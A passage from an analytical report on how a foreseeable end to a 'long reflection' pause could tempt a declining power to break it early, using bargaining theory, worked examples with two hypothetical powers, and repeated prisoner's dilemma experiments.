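# How the approaching end of a long reflection tempts parties to break it early, and which exit rules reduce the temptation

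## What a long reflection is and how it could end

A long reflection is a proposed period, lasting anywhere from decades to many thousands of years, in which humanity avoids irreversible steps, such as settling other star systems, while it works out what is worth doing with its future. The idea comes from philosophers who study the very long term. William MacAskill described it in two 2018 interviews and in his book *What We Owe the Future* (2022), and Toby Ord developed it in *The Precipice* (2020). The online reference entry *Long reflection* lists the three phases of Ord's plan for humanity. First, people reduce existential risk (the risk of extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects) to a very low level. Then they reflect, and they act on the largest scale only after that.

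Most discussion of a long reflection is about whether it would be good, and much less is about how it would end. That gap matters most if several rival powers exercise restraint together, because each then has to consider what position it will be in when the restraint ends.

The case for waiting starts from past moral errors. In an interview published by Wiblin and Harris (2018), *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters*, MacAskill gave the example of Aristotle, who was brilliant and deeply committed to ethics but thought slavery was justified because some people needed it in order to have good things. People today probably hold views that will look as bad to their descendants, and a civilisation that spread across the galaxy now would take those views with it. Delay also seems to sacrifice little, because if humanity or its successors last for billions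 of years, MacAskill argued, ten thousand years of thought is like the few minutes a person might spend before choosing a career.

Some who share the worry doubt that lack of time is the main problem. In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Dai (2026) argued that humans are currently too flawed to build or oversee very powerful AI safely, and that more time to think would not fix this by itself.

### How long, and what would stop

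Proponents have suggested very different lengths. MacAskill spoke of ten thousand years in one 2018 interview and perhaps a million in another. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects both passages, along with the research agenda of the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research centre, which gives "perhaps tens of thousands of years". Wei Dai wrote in 2019 of thousands or millions of years. Ord's guess in *The Precipice* was centuries or more, and MacAskill's 2022 book gives many centuries. At the short end, the essay *For A Deep Reflection* argues that AI could at some point do more reflecting in a few years than humans could in a thousand.

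Few of these figures rest on an estimate of how long moral inquiry takes. Most come from arguments that a delay of a given length is acceptable. Ord returned to the question in 2026, in the discussion under *The Long (Self-)Correction*, where he wrote that the period would ideally last thousands of years, with millions as the upper bound before delay starts to forfeit an appreciable fraction of the future. A limit millions of years away gives anyone designing an ending no practical deadline, so the period will stop because people decide to stop it or because it breaks down.

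Ord wrote in *The Precipice* that life and progress in most areas would carry on during a long reflection, and compared the period to the Renaissance, whose intellectual projects ran for centuries alongside everything else. In his more specific 2026 comments, he would delay radical technologies and choices, such as superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and a spread of humanity through the galaxy. People would then adopt them case by case, after finding that the risk was low, that a safer version existed or that the risk could not be avoided. He denies ever having proposed a ban on all new technology, and thinks critics such as the economist Robin Hanson have attacked that position instead of his own.

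MacAskill also wants many things to continue. Greater intelligence, better empirical knowledge and more empathy seem good on almost any moral view, so a long reflection should encourage them. In *What We Owe the Future* he adds cultural experiment and fairly free migration, because where people choose to live is some evidence of which societies are better. He would also stop any one culture from growing strong enough to conquer the others, possibly through international limits on countries' populations. This safeguard matters because countries that may trade, invent and take in migrants will not keep the same relative strength for fifty years, let alone a thousand.

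It is less clear whether the long reflection would come before or after superintelligence. Ord says he pictured it coming before, and thinks MacAskill did too. Yet MacAskill in 2018 described a humanity that already had vast intelligence at its disposal, and *For A Deep Reflection* relies on AI for much of the thinking. The end of the reflection could therefore make superintelligence available, or the galaxies, or both. In this report, the *pause* is the agreed restraint, whatever activity it covers, and the *restart* is the moment when that activity becomes permissible again.

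### What the proponents say about the ending

Ord has been the most explicit about how a long reflection could end. In the passages of *The Precipice* that MichaelA quotes, the ultimate aim is a final answer to the question of what kind of future would be best. Humanity could act before reaching that answer, as long as it had enough confidence in the broad shape of its goal before each bold and potentially irreversible action. On this account, the reflection may end through a series of large steps, each with its own test, rather than on a single day. For options that would close off many others, the most extreme being deliberate extinction, Ord suggested delaying the ability to choose them or requiring a large supermajority, as constitutions often do. The supermajority proposal leaves open whose votes would count.

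In a 2020 interview, which a commenter quotes under MichaelA's collection, Ord said that the conclusion should be one that people in a thousand years would still accept, unlike a political battle that stops wherever the current balance of power leaves it. But he is wary of giving the process a formal structure, since moral progress over the last three thousand years had none and a formal procedure could get stuck. These two wishes are hard to reconcile, because if no procedure governs the ending, the balance of power will settle it.

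MacAskill hopes that well-informed people with enough time would converge. He told Wiblin and Harris that if they did not, they could compromise, with part of civilisation pursuing art and ordinary flourishing and other parts pursuing something like pure bliss. In his other 2018 interview, he raised the idea of dividing the universe into ten billion equal shares, one for each person alive, and letting people trade them. He was unsure whether anyone could enforce such a division far into the future, and he doubted that it was the best process, since many shareholders might miss the moral truth if there is one. His main comment on how to structure the period was that he would like to see more work on it. The Global Priorities Institute's agenda also leaves implementation as a research question.

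Dai complains that advocates of an AI pause rarely say how long it should last or what it is for. He proposes a correction with no set end date, which would continue until humans could rightly justify reshaping the universe and might never succeed. He also worries that people could end the process early because they are collectively overconfident that they are ready. Owen Cotton-Barratt, quoted in *Long Reflection Reading List* (Aldred 2024), doubts that reflection needs to be a distinct phase. It might instead continue indefinitely, taking up new questions as they arise.

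These authors have written very little about who would declare the period over, by what procedure, and who would get what afterwards. Aldred looked for work on a closely related problem, how a country that reached superintelligence first could make a believable promise to share power with the rest, and found none on that exact issue. When a reader asked MichaelA how anyone would stop unilateral action during a long reflection, MichaelA replied that nobody seemed to have a detailed answer, but hoped that a humanity which had already made itself safe would have found some decent answers on the way.

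### One authority or several powers

How much this silence matters depends on who enforces the pause. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi discusses several ways of preventing competition from pushing the world in a direction almost nobody would choose. One is a world government, which could use its monopoly on force to forbid whatever gives a competitive advantage. Under such a government, the end of a long reflection would be a change of policy. A group that had been losing ground could do little about it beforehand, because the government would stop it, and the same government would still be there afterward to enforce the division it had announced.

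A world government would not completely solve the problem. Assadi points out that it could last a million years and then dissolve into competing states, and a region that saw the break-up coming would have the same reasons to prepare as an independent power does. *Long reflection* also raises the objection that creating such a government may itself be the kind of irreversible step that the period is meant to postpone.

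The alternative is coordination among separate powers, but nobody can enforce their agreement. Firms can rely on national courts to enforce their contracts, whereas Assadi observes that sovereign states currently have no equivalent way to bind one another.

People sometimes cooperate without a ruler. Assadi's example, which comes from the political economist Elinor Ostrom, is the fishing community of Alanya in Turkey. In the 1970s the fishers limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered spots and drew lots for starting places. Each fisher moved along by one spot every day, and the fishers did the monitoring and enforcement themselves. The rotation gave everyone the same run of good and bad spots over the year, so keeping to the rules made nobody's prospects worse. Rival powers in a long reflection would have no such rotation unless they designed one, and they might be waiting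 for a division that happens only once.

### Two powers and one restart

Suppose two powers, Alta and Bora, can each build ships to claim other star systems permanently. They agree not to launch any until their peoples have worked out what would be worth doing there. Each is a *party* to the pause, meaning a power that has agreed to it and could break it. The agreement doesn't restrict ordinary life, so both economies keep growing.

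Once launches resume, no court will divide the stars between Alta and Bora, and the side with more shipyards will reach more of them. Each side's *restart position* is the share of the contested systems it can expect to get after launches resume. When they sign, the two positions are about equal. Then Bora's economy begins to outgrow Alta's, and Alta's planners see no reason for the trend to stop. This makes Alta the *declining party* and Bora the *rising party*.

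Alta has lost nothing so far, because Bora can't use its extra shipyards to claim stars while the pause holds. If Alta believed that the pause would last for ever, it wouldn't expect to lose any stars to Bora's lead in shipbuilding, though it might have other reasons to fear a stronger neighbour. Once the pause ends, however, Bora can use that lead to claim stars at Alta's expense. Bora may see the danger and promise an even split whatever happens, and it may even mean it. But Bora would have to keep the promise just when it is best able to break it, and Alta knows this. Bargaining theorists call this a commitment problem.

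Alta might therefore consider launching openly while the two are still nearly equal, launching in secret in the hope that Bora finds out too late, or attacking Bora's shipyards. Any of these would be *breaking the pause*, or defection. Alta would give up whatever it hoped to learn from further reflection and might start a war. Its leaders would probably keep waiting if they expected only a slight decline, but they might not if they expected to reach the restart with almost nothing. They could decide to launch while sincerely believing that both peoples needed another thousand years to think, so this danger differs from the overconfidence that Dai has in mind.

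### Three exit rules

An *exit rule* determines when and how a pause ends. A *fixed end date* is a restart date set in the agreement. An *open-ended pause* has no stated end date and lasts until the parties change it or it fails. A *consensus exit rule* ends the pause only when all the parties, or a stated large majority of them, agree. Designers can combine these, for example by setting an end date that a large majority may postpone.

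In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), Ord prefers a moratorium on superintelligence to a pause. By a pause he means restraint after which development resumes automatically, whereas lifting a moratorium would require society to decide that there was a compelling case for doing so. Ord accepts that a moratorium could go badly, with many actors just below the permitted limit and ready to race when it lifts. He also thinks that a long moratorium might become normal and easier to maintain.

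The crowding he describes can happen whenever actors expect the limit to end, even if the agreement sets no date. A *scheduled* end is one that the parties have written down, and a *foreseeable* end is one that they can predict, whatever the text says. Alta and Bora might have an open-ended pause and still see its end approaching, because their philosophers are converging or because new ships are becoming too easy to hide. Under a consensus exit rule, they could count the parties still holding out. Under Ord's step-by-step test, they could watch confidence build towards each separate decision. A scheduled date can also be a poor forecast, if everyone expects the parties to postpone it. Predictions vary in precision too, and knowing only the century of the restart gives parties less reason to act than knowing the week.

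The claim to be tested covers any foreseeable end, and a fixed date is only the clearest case. Once the parties can see roughly when restraint will stop, the positions they expect to hold when it does become decisive. A party that is losing ground may therefore break the pause early, while it can still do so on tolerable terms.

This can happen only if relative strength keeps shifting during the pause, strength at the restart largely determines who gets what, and the declining party has some move that leaves it better off than waiting, even after the other side responds. Alta might have no reason to move before a published end date if Alta and Bora could make an equal division enforceable, or if Bora could detect and reverse any launch within days.

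## Calculating when a party gains by breaking the pause

Alta will break the pause if it expects to be better off breaking it than waiting. Bora would lose if that happened and would give something up to prevent it, so the calculation has to begin with what Bora can credibly offer Alta.

### Why a promise from the rising party fails

Fighting destroys things, so for any war there is some peaceful division of the stakes that both sides would have preferred. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) examines why rational leaders sometimes fail to agree on one. One reason is that states hide or exaggerate their strength. But Fearon also showed that two states that know everything about each other can still go to war if they face a commitment problem like Alta and Bora's.

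In his model, two states divide a flow of benefits worth 1 in each period. The rising state makes a demand every period, and the declining state either accepts or fights. Whoever wins a war takes the whole flow from then on. The rising state would win with probability p1 today and with a higher probability, p2, from the next period onward. Once it is stronger, it will demand as much as the declining state would give up to avoid a war. The declining state can foresee this. The most the rising state can do to make up for it is to hand over everything today, for one period, and the declining state will still attack if

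δ·p2 − p1 > c(1 − δ)²

Here c is the declining state's cost of war, and δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight both states give to the next period relative to the present one. Roughly, the declining state attacks if its expected loss of power is large compared with its cost of war.

A party that expects to be weaker later can want to act now even if it does not expect an attack. This is the *preventive motive*. Fearon argues that such a party fears the peace it will have to accept later. He gives the example of the 1991 war over Kuwait. Even if Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have had great leverage over the oil supply. Alta's leaders could likewise regard Bora as a decent and peaceful neighbour and still dread dividing the stars with it in thirty years, when Alta is weaker.

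Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), put the argument into a more general form. Suppose that each side can use force at any time to lock in some share of the benefits, and that using force destroys part of them. The bargaining surplus is whatever remains after subtracting what the two sides could lock in separately, so it measures what peace saves. Peace breaks down if the amount the rising side can lock in grows by more than this surplus from one period to the next. When both sides are patient and war destroys a fraction d of the benefits, the condition becomes

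Δ(1 − d) > d

where Δ is the jump in the rising side's chance of winning. If war would destroy a tenth of the benefits, a jump of more than about 11 percentage points is enough. If it would destroy a quarter, the jump has to exceed 33 points.

The speed of a power shift matters in this condition as much as its size. When power shifts slowly, the two sides can keep adjusting their bargain, so the declining side concedes a little at a time and never loses enough in one step to make war worthwhile. By this test, a decline of one percentage point a year looks harmless.

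But a pause prevents this gradual adjustment. Nobody divides any stars before the restart, so Bora has none to hand over in year five to compensate for what Alta will lose in year thirty. Unless Bora can compensate Alta in some other way, Alta has to compare its position today with its position at the restart, and thirty small shifts add up to one large shift. Krainin (2015) found that slow but persistent shifts can cause preventive wars in models of this kind too, sometimes only after a delay.

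The same logic can lead a party to take an irreversible step it would rather postpone. Powell's later survey, *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, describes a model by de Figueiredo of political parties whose ideal policy changes with circumstances. A party confident of staying in office keeps its policy flexible, but one that expects to lose office soon and stay out for a long time locks in a rigid policy. It would rather make a clumsy choice itself than leave a better-informed one to its opponents. Alta would be acting in much the same way if it settled the stars before its philosophers had finished.

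### What breaking the pause has to change

If a shift in power causes a war and power is still shifting when the war ends, the cause remains. *The Armed Peace* (Leventoğlu and Slantchev, 2007) raises this objection to the usual theory. Destroying the opponent would remove the cause, but 67 of the 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991 ended short of total military victory.

In one model of war, two sides fight a series of battles and can settle between battles, but either can launch a surprise attack after a settlement. Each side is tempted by the other's remaining resources, which shrink with every battle. Eventually a surprise attack would win too little to justify more fighting, and peace can hold. In a worked example, each side has 30 units of resources and they dispute a prize of 12. Each battle uses up 1 unit of each side's resources and carries an 18% chance that one side collapses.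 They must fight twelve battles before a settlement can hold. The chance that both survive that long is only about 9%, and if they do, each ends up with 24 units. Either could have kept 30 by giving up the whole prize at the outset.

Leventoğlu and Slantchev also found that a large shift is not enough to cause war. Two sides could keep the peace by threatening a long enough fight, but such threats are hard to believe when both would want to settle at the first opportunity. Bora might threaten to answer any breach by abandoning restraint for good. But if Bora still values the reflection, Alta can expect it to return to negotiations.

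For Alta, then, breaking the pause is worthwhile only if it changes what happens at the restart. Settling star systems would change that if Alta can hold on to them, but bombing Bora's shipyards might not, because Bora can rebuild them before then.

### A thirty-year pause with a steady decline

In this example, 100 points represent all the contested star systems. Alta and Bora would each get 50 if launches resumed today. The pause is due to last thirty years, and Alta's share falls by 1 point a year, so Alta would get 20 points at the restart and Bora 80. Each party also gains 0.2 points per year of pause from what it learns and the risks it avoids. A party that breaks the pause ends it for both, fixes the shares at their current level, and loses 10 points through reduced trade, retaliation and damage.

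If Alta waits to the end, it gets its 20 points plus thirty years of benefit at 0.2, which makes 26. If it breaks on the first day, it gets 50 minus 10, which makes 40. After t years, breaking gives it a share of 50 − t, plus 0.2t in benefits already received, minus 10. This comes to 40 − 0.8t, and it exceeds 26 until t reaches 17.5. The general rule for a steady decline is that the declining party gains by breaking while

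(yearly loss − yearly benefit) × years remaining > cost of breaking

With these numbers, 0.8 times the years remaining has to exceed 10, so Alta gains by breaking while more than 12.5 years remain.

In this example, the last months are the safest. Alta would gain 14 points by breaking the pause at the start and nothing by breaking it with 12.5 years to go. In the final days, it would lose 10 points to save almost nothing. When a party's decline is steady and everyone can foresee it, that party has the most to save by breaking the pause at the beginning.

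A party that foresaw all this would probably refuse to sign, so the danger arises when Alta's planners first recognise the trend. If they recognise it in year three, Alta has 27 years of decline ahead and gains 11.6 points by breaking the pause. If they recognise it in year twenty, it is too late for Alta to gain by breaking. At this rate of decline, Alta would also not have gained by breaking a twelve-year pause, even at the start.

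The result changes for much longer pauses, because Alta can never lose more than its 50 points, while the benefits of reflection keep adding up. At 0.2 points a year, a 200-year pause is worth 40 points. If the pause were longer than that, even a party certain to lose everything by the restart would have no reason to break it at the start. This assumes that the yearly benefit stays constant. If the most useful thinking comes early, the later centuries offer less protection against breaking.

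### Losses that come late

Now suppose Alta keeps its 50 points for twenty-five years and then loses 30 of them in the last five, at 6 points a year, perhaps because Bora is building a new kind of shipyard that won't be in use until then. Waiting to the end still gives Alta 26 points, but the best time to break has changed.

| Year in which Alta breaks | Alta's total, steady decline | Alta's total, late decline |
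|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 10 | 32 | 42 |
| 20 | 24 | 44 |
| 25 | 20 | 45 |
| 28 | 17.6 | 27.6 |
| 30 | 16 | 16 |
| Never | 26 | 26 |

In the late case, Alta does better by breaking the pause on the first day than by never breaking it. It does better still by collecting the pause's benefits for twenty-five years and breaking just before the decline begins, when it gains 19 points. After that, each year of waiting reduces the gain by 5.8 points, so Alta still benefits from breaking until about 1.7 years before the restart. Twenty-five quiet years are therefore not evidence that the pause will hold.

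News can have the same effect. Suppose everyone knows that one party will lose 30 points in the last five years, but nobody learns which until year 25. Until then, each party expects to do equally well and has no reason to break the pause. The loser is then in Alta's position in the table and gains 19 points by breaking at once. If the loser learned of the loss only as it happened, it would have no time to avoid it by breaking. The dangerous period is therefore between learning of a large loss and suffering it. Late news of a slow decline does little harm, because losing 1 point a year for five years puts only 4 points at stake after counting the benefits of waiting.

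An attack that only resets the contest also gains the most when it comes late. Suppose Alta can bomb Bora's shipyards and bring the two back to 50 points each. The pause then resumes, and Alta again loses a point a year. An attack in year 5 would leave Alta with 25 points when the pause ends. That is 5 more than it would have had otherwise, but the attack would do Alta 10 points' worth of harm. An attack in year 28 would leave it with 48. A planner therefore has to ask whether a breach would settle the shares permanently or only postpone the decline, because the answer can reverse whether it is better to attack early or late.

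### Moving shortly before the others

A party that is not in decline may also want to break the pause if it fears that another party will break it first. Levy, a scholar of preventive war, distinguishes states that want war soon because they expect worse conditions later from states that do not want war but feel they must strike before the other side does. These motives can conflict. In 1914, German leaders wanted a war to stop the rise of Russia, but insisted on letting Russia mobilise first so that Russia would take the blame.

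The *head-start motive* is the incentive to launch first, the pause's counterpart to striking first. Suppose the party that moves first gains 12 points at the other's expense, through the best systems or the earliest factories, and loses the usual 10 by moving. On the eve of the restart, there are no further years of reflection to lose, so a party that moves alone comes out 2 points ahead and its rival loses 12. If both move at once, neither gets a head start and each loses 10. Each party therefore does better by moving, whatever the other does. If the other waits, moving brings a gain of 2 instead of 0, and if the other moves, it reduces the loss from 12 to 10. Both would still prefer that neither moved.

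Fearon compares such a situation to two gunslingers, each of whom would rather live in peace than fight but would most like to shoot the other in the back. He showed that no peaceful division is safe if the difference between what a side gets by attacking first and what it gets when attacked exceeds the combined damage war would do to both sides. Here a party gets 12 points more by moving first and 12 fewer by moving second, a difference of 24, and the combined damage is 20, so no division of the stars would be safe. If a head start were worth only 8 points, the difference would be 16 and an equal division could hold.

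Powell showed that this is the preventive problem in another form. A party that holds back gives its rival the chance to strike first, and that chance is itself a sudden shift of power against it. The timing differs, though. Two parties that are not declining would each gain by moving first at any point in the last ten years of the pause, but not earlier, when the remaining benefits of reflection are worth more than 2 points. Bora, which gains ground with every year of waiting, would be tempted only in the last twenty months. Alta now has both motives and gains by breaking at any time, though still most at the start. Each party also wants to move a little before the other, which can make an early break tempting even sooner, just as cooperation can unravel backward from a known last round.

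Even in 1914, when European leaders held extreme views about the advantage of striking first, Fearon found none who thought it large enough to make war inevitable whatever the diplomats agreed. He thinks such advantages usually make other disputes harder to settle and seldom start wars on their own. Similarly, a modest head start could lead a party to break a pause when its preventive motive alone would be slightly too weak.

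### How large a head start in space would be

Whether 12 points is reasonable depends on how settlement works. New Space Economy's *First Mover Typology for the Space Domain (RAND 2023)* (2023) summarises a report on military planning by the research organisation RAND. It proposes measuring the advantage of a first move against what the mover could have expected by waiting, allowing for how adversaries respond. In the example, a head start is worth 12 points against a patient rival and 24 against one that was about to launch. According to the summary, an advantage won by investing first can also fade as adversaries adapt.

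Having an idea first does not guarantee being the first to use it. According to RAND, the Soviet marshal Nikolai Ogarkov worked out the theory of a smaller, high-technology army in the 1970s and 1980s, but the United States invested heavily in a version of it and fielded the weapons. In a pause that leaves research unrestricted, Alta could publish every important design and still be second to launch.

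People who expect a large head start usually argue from growth. Machines in space could use local materials and sunlight to build more machines, which would build still more. If both parties start at the same size and grow at the same rate until the resources run out, the first mover's share depends on how many doublings it is ahead. A lead of seven-tenths of a doubling turns an equal division into 62 to 38, the 12-point advantage assumed above. If space industry doubles every year, that lead is about eight and a half months, and a seven-month lead is enough to offset a 10-point loss from breaking the pause. If it doubles every ten years, the first mover needs a lead of about seven years to gain the same 12 points, and its rival would probably notice in time.

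The argument is weaker for travel between the stars. A follower whose ships are 1% faster will overtake a party with a one-year lead after about a century of travel, and most of the galaxy's stars are much more than a century away. A party that waits for better engines could therefore reach more systems than one that rushes. This no longer holds once ships travel close to the speed of light, because nobody can build much faster ones. Arriving first also matters little if a later party can easily take the system by force.

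*Value lock-in is happening now*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a long reflection before expansion will not happen, and that what matters most is who goes to the Moon and Mars and how they organise their societies. One commenter doubts that settlement will come soon, citing the social and economic barriers to living on Mars, and expects a few landings for show followed by half a century of neglect, as happened with the Moon. Another commenter replies that people would have said the same of reusable rockets and human-level AI fifteen years earlier.

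They are partly talking about different things. A small base on Mars that depends on supplies from Earth would give its owner almost none of the 100 points, however early it was built. An automated industry that can copy itself might give its owner a great many within a few years, without any human settlers. The commenter's doubts apply mostly to the base. Small settlements could still harm a pause in another way. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* warns that if rival groups rush to settle independently, humanity will find it harder to agree on a period of reflection.

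If the restart also permits superintelligence, the head start could be even larger. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to that case and concludes that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war as one state comes close to building superintelligence.

### Changing the assumptions

In the example, both parties know their future shares exactly. Real leaders rely on forecasts, and near the threshold a small error can change their decision. If Alta's share is actually falling by 0.5 points a year, it loses 9 points, net of benefits, by waiting thirty years, which is less than it would lose by breaking the pause. If its planners believe the figure is 0.6, they expect a net loss of 12 points and break the pause. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* explains that the theory is hard to test statistically because it depends on the shift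 in power that leaders expected, while most data record only the power that states had. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so whether a particular war breaks out is partly a matter of chance. The 12.5-year threshold is better read as the point around which the risk changes than as a date before which Alta is sure to act.

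The example may also be too generous in giving Alta 20 points at the restart, a share that reflects its strength. In Fearon's model, the stronger side demands more than its strength alone would justify, since it knows the weaker side would give up something extra to avoid a war. If Bora could demand the 10 points that Alta would lose in a conflict, Alta would get only 10 points at the restart. Alta would then lose 10 points whether or not it broke the pause, so that loss would not deter it, and breaking would be worthwhile right up to the last day. Planners should therefore estimate the bargain each party will have to accept, which may be worse than its share of the shipyards suggests.

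Discounting, or giving less weight to later gains, makes leaders more likely to break the pause if the rewards come quickly and less likely if they come late. Suppose Alta discounts the future at 2% a year and could enjoy its star systems as soon as it claimed them. It would then gain by breaking until about 8.5 years before the restart, instead of 12.5. But settlement may bring no rewards until after the planned restart, regardless of who launches when, while the losses from breaking come immediately. In that case Alta's gain from breaking on the first day drops from 14 points to about 2, and at a discount rate of 3% it would not break at all.

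The assumption that Bora pays nothing during the pause matters most. If Alta breaks on the first day, Bora gets 50 points instead of the 86 it would get from a completed pause, so it would give up as much as 36 to prevent this. Alta needs only 14 to keep waiting. It loses 0.8 points by waiting another year, so Bora could pay it that much each year in money, technology or trade concessions, and stop after seventeen and a half years. Neither side would have to trust a distant promise, because Alta could break the pause as soon as Bora missed a payment.

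Bora may not have enough to give at the right time. Powell's later survey describes this as a kind of liquidity constraint, because a party can hand over only what it has today, though loans or outside aid can help. When the loss comes in the last five years, Bora would have to hand over 5.8 points a year for a little over three years, seven times the rate needed for a steady decline. If a point stands for a hundredth of all the reachable stars, it isn't obvious that anything on Earth is worth even one point.

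Bora could instead limit its own strength. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux 2011) showed, in a model where both sides have full information, that shifts in power never lead to war if states can negotiate over the sources of that power, as they do when they create demilitarised zones or give up weapons programmes. Bora could keep growing if it held Alta's decline to just over half a point a year, because Alta would then reach the restart with 34 points and have no reason to break the pause. Shipyards are fairly easy to count and cap, but a long reflection is supposed to leave trade, invention and migration free, and these may be what is making Bora stronger.

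Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* reports Debs and Monteiro's finding that if every military investment is visible, the threat of a preventive attack deters states from making investments that would upset the balance, so the commitment problem never arises. On this argument, war requires some doubt about what the other side is building. Inspecting shipyards can reduce that doubt, but it doesn't help much against shifts caused by ordinary economic growth, which nobody chose as a military investment or can easily stop.

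Finally, the penalty for breaking may not be fixed at 10 points. If sanctions end on the planned restart date, the penalty shrinks as that date approaches. At a third of a point for each remaining year, Alta would lose 10 points by breaking at the start and almost nothing by breaking at the end. It would then gain by breaking at any stage, even for a tiny head start on the last day. Secrecy also lowers the expected penalty. A party with an even chance of escaping all punishment expects to lose 5 points instead of 10, and gains by breaking until 6.25 years remain.

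The losses that matter in this calculation are those of whoever makes the decision. Powell shows that a governing faction may choose a war that is bad for its country if fighting improves its own chances of staying in power.

Keeping the pause can be expensive too. In a 1953 letter, President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war. Powell uses the letter to show that a state may attack to escape the expense of standing guard. If Alta gains 0.2 points a year from reflection but loses 0.6 by watching Bora, the pause leaves it 0.4 points worse off each year. Alta would then gain by breaking the pause with more than twenty-five years remaining, even if its share were not falling, provided that breaking let it stop watching Bora.

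## How people behave when they know which round is the last

The calculations so far assume that leaders look ahead to the restart and work backward from it. Since 1950, experimenters have studied whether people reason this way, mostly with a game called the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

### A game with a known last round

In each round, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. The payoffs below come from *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Mao, Dworkin and colleagues, 2017). Here the players are Alta and Bora, with Alta's points listed first.

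| | Bora cooperates | Bora defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alta cooperates | 5, 5 | 1, 7 |
| Alta defects | 7, 1 | 3, 3 |

Alta earns 2 more points by defecting, whatever Bora does. Bora is in the same position, so if they play only once, both defect and get 3 points each, although they would have got 5 each if both had cooperated.

Repetition can change this, because each player can punish the other later. Suppose both cooperate until someone defects and then defect for good, a strategy called *grim trigger*. A defector gains 2 points once and loses 2 in every later round. If the chance of another round is always at least 50%, a player can't expect to gain by defecting.

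If both players know that there will be exactly ten rounds, both defect in round ten, because nobody can punish them afterward. In round nine, each knows that the other will defect in round ten regardless, so cooperating gains nothing and both defect then too. The same reasoning, called *backward induction*, applies to round eight and so on back to the first round. Each player ends up with 30 points instead of 50, and the argument works just as well for a thousand rounds.

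*A Continuous Dilemma* (Friedman and Oprea, 2012) traces the argument to private correspondence from the mathematician John Nash. Merrill Flood quoted it in 1952 when he reported an informal experiment of about 100 rounds, in which the two subjects still cooperated some of the time.

### How cooperation can survive a known end

Backward induction requires each player to be certain that the other cares only about points and reasons correctly, to be certain that the other is certain of this, and so on without limit. Facts that both players know in this way are called *common knowledge*.

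Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, relaxed this assumption slightly. Suppose Bora thinks there is a small chance that Alta is committed to tit-for-tat, which means cooperating at first and then copying the other player's previous move. If Alta is instead a calculating player, it has a reason to imitate a committed one, because its first unprovoked defection would give it away and both would then defect for the rest of the game. Bora also gains from the imitation, so it cooperates too.

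Kreps and colleagues proved that the number of rounds with any defection has an upper limit, which depends on the payoffs and the chance of commitment but not on the length of the game. Most rounds in a long enough game are therefore cooperative, provided the players don't settle into one pattern of play when another would suit both better. The guarantee is weak for short games. With the payoffs above and a 10% chance of commitment, it applies only to rounds with more than about 83 still to come. But the limit is loose, and Kreps and colleagues mention a case in which defection should appear only in the last round.

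In this model, a calculating player and a committed one behave the same way until near the end. Alta could therefore infer little from decades of good conduct by Bora about what Bora would do in the final years.

Benoit and Krishna showed in 1985 that cooperation can also survive a known end if the game has more than one equilibrium and the players prefer some of these to others. An equilibrium is an outcome that neither player can improve on by changing only its own choice. Suppose that after the tenth round Alta and Bora play one more, which has two equilibria, an orderly division worth 5 points to each and a scramble worth 2. They agree to the orderly division if nobody has defected before, and to the scramble otherwise. Defecting in round ten then gains a player 2 points in that round but loses it 3 in the next. The threat is believable because a player who expects the other to scramble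 does best by scrambling too.

A restart could have this structure, but only if neither power could gain by breaking the orderly division while the other kept to it. If each would rather cheat, the restart is another prisoner's dilemma and the argument unravels as before.

Uncertainty about the number of rounds can also stop the unravelling. In *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Neyman showed that even a very small departure from common knowledge of that number can make cooperation possible. Backward induction starts from a round that both players know to be the last, that both know the other knows to be the last, and so on, so it cannot begin without this common knowledge.

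Bruttel, Güth and Kamecke tested this idea in *Finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma experiments without a commonly known end* (2012). They told one player the true number of rounds and the other a number that was five too low, without revealing which was which. A player who heard "ten" knew the game would last either ten or fifteen rounds, and that the other player had heard either five or fifteen. Both knew the game would end, but they had no commonly known last round to reason back from. Many players kept cooperating beyond the number they had heard.

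### How experience moves the breakdown earlier

People seldom start defecting in the first round of a long game, even though backward induction implies that they should. In *End Behavior in Sequences of Finite Prisoner's Dilemma Supergames*, Selten and Stoecker (1986) had 35 first-year economics and business students each play 25 ten-round games. The students believed they would face a new opponent in every game.

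At first, few pairs cooperated for long. By the last five games, 96% of games followed one pattern, in which both players cooperated for at least the first four rounds and, once either had defected, both defected until the end. The average round in which players intended to defect fell from 9.2 in the thirteenth game to 7.4 in the twenty-fifth. In one group of six players it reached 5.5, while in another it was still 9.0.

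Selten and Stoecker explained the shift toward earlier defection with a simple model of learning. A player whose opponent defected first will probably plan to defect one round sooner next time, while a player who defected first may wonder whether waiting would have been better. They couldn't tell whether the shift would continue until cooperation disappeared or stop before then.

They also objected to the theory of Kreps and colleagues, which predicts that even beginners will cooperate until near the end. The students in their experiment had to learn to cooperate, and only then discovered the advantage of defecting late. But Andreoni and Miller tested the theory directly in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and found that it predicted behaviour well. The two results are compatible if players need some experience to find out how many others are willing to cooperate.

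Later experiments gave conflicting results on whether experience leads people to defect earlier. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalysed data on 340 subjects from five of them and found two opposing kinds of learning. Beginners often switch between cooperating and defecting. With practice, they adopt a *threshold strategy*, cooperating for as long as the other player does, up to a chosen round, and defecting from then on. This raises cooperation in the early rounds. But the best reply to someone who plans to defect in round eight is to defect in round seven, so the thresholds gradually move earlier. An experiment that stops too soon may show only the rise in early cooperation.

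Embrey and colleagues then ran their own experiment with New York University students, who played 20 or 30 games of either four or eight rounds. Some faced a strong temptation to defect and a heavy loss if the other player defected on them, while others faced less of both.

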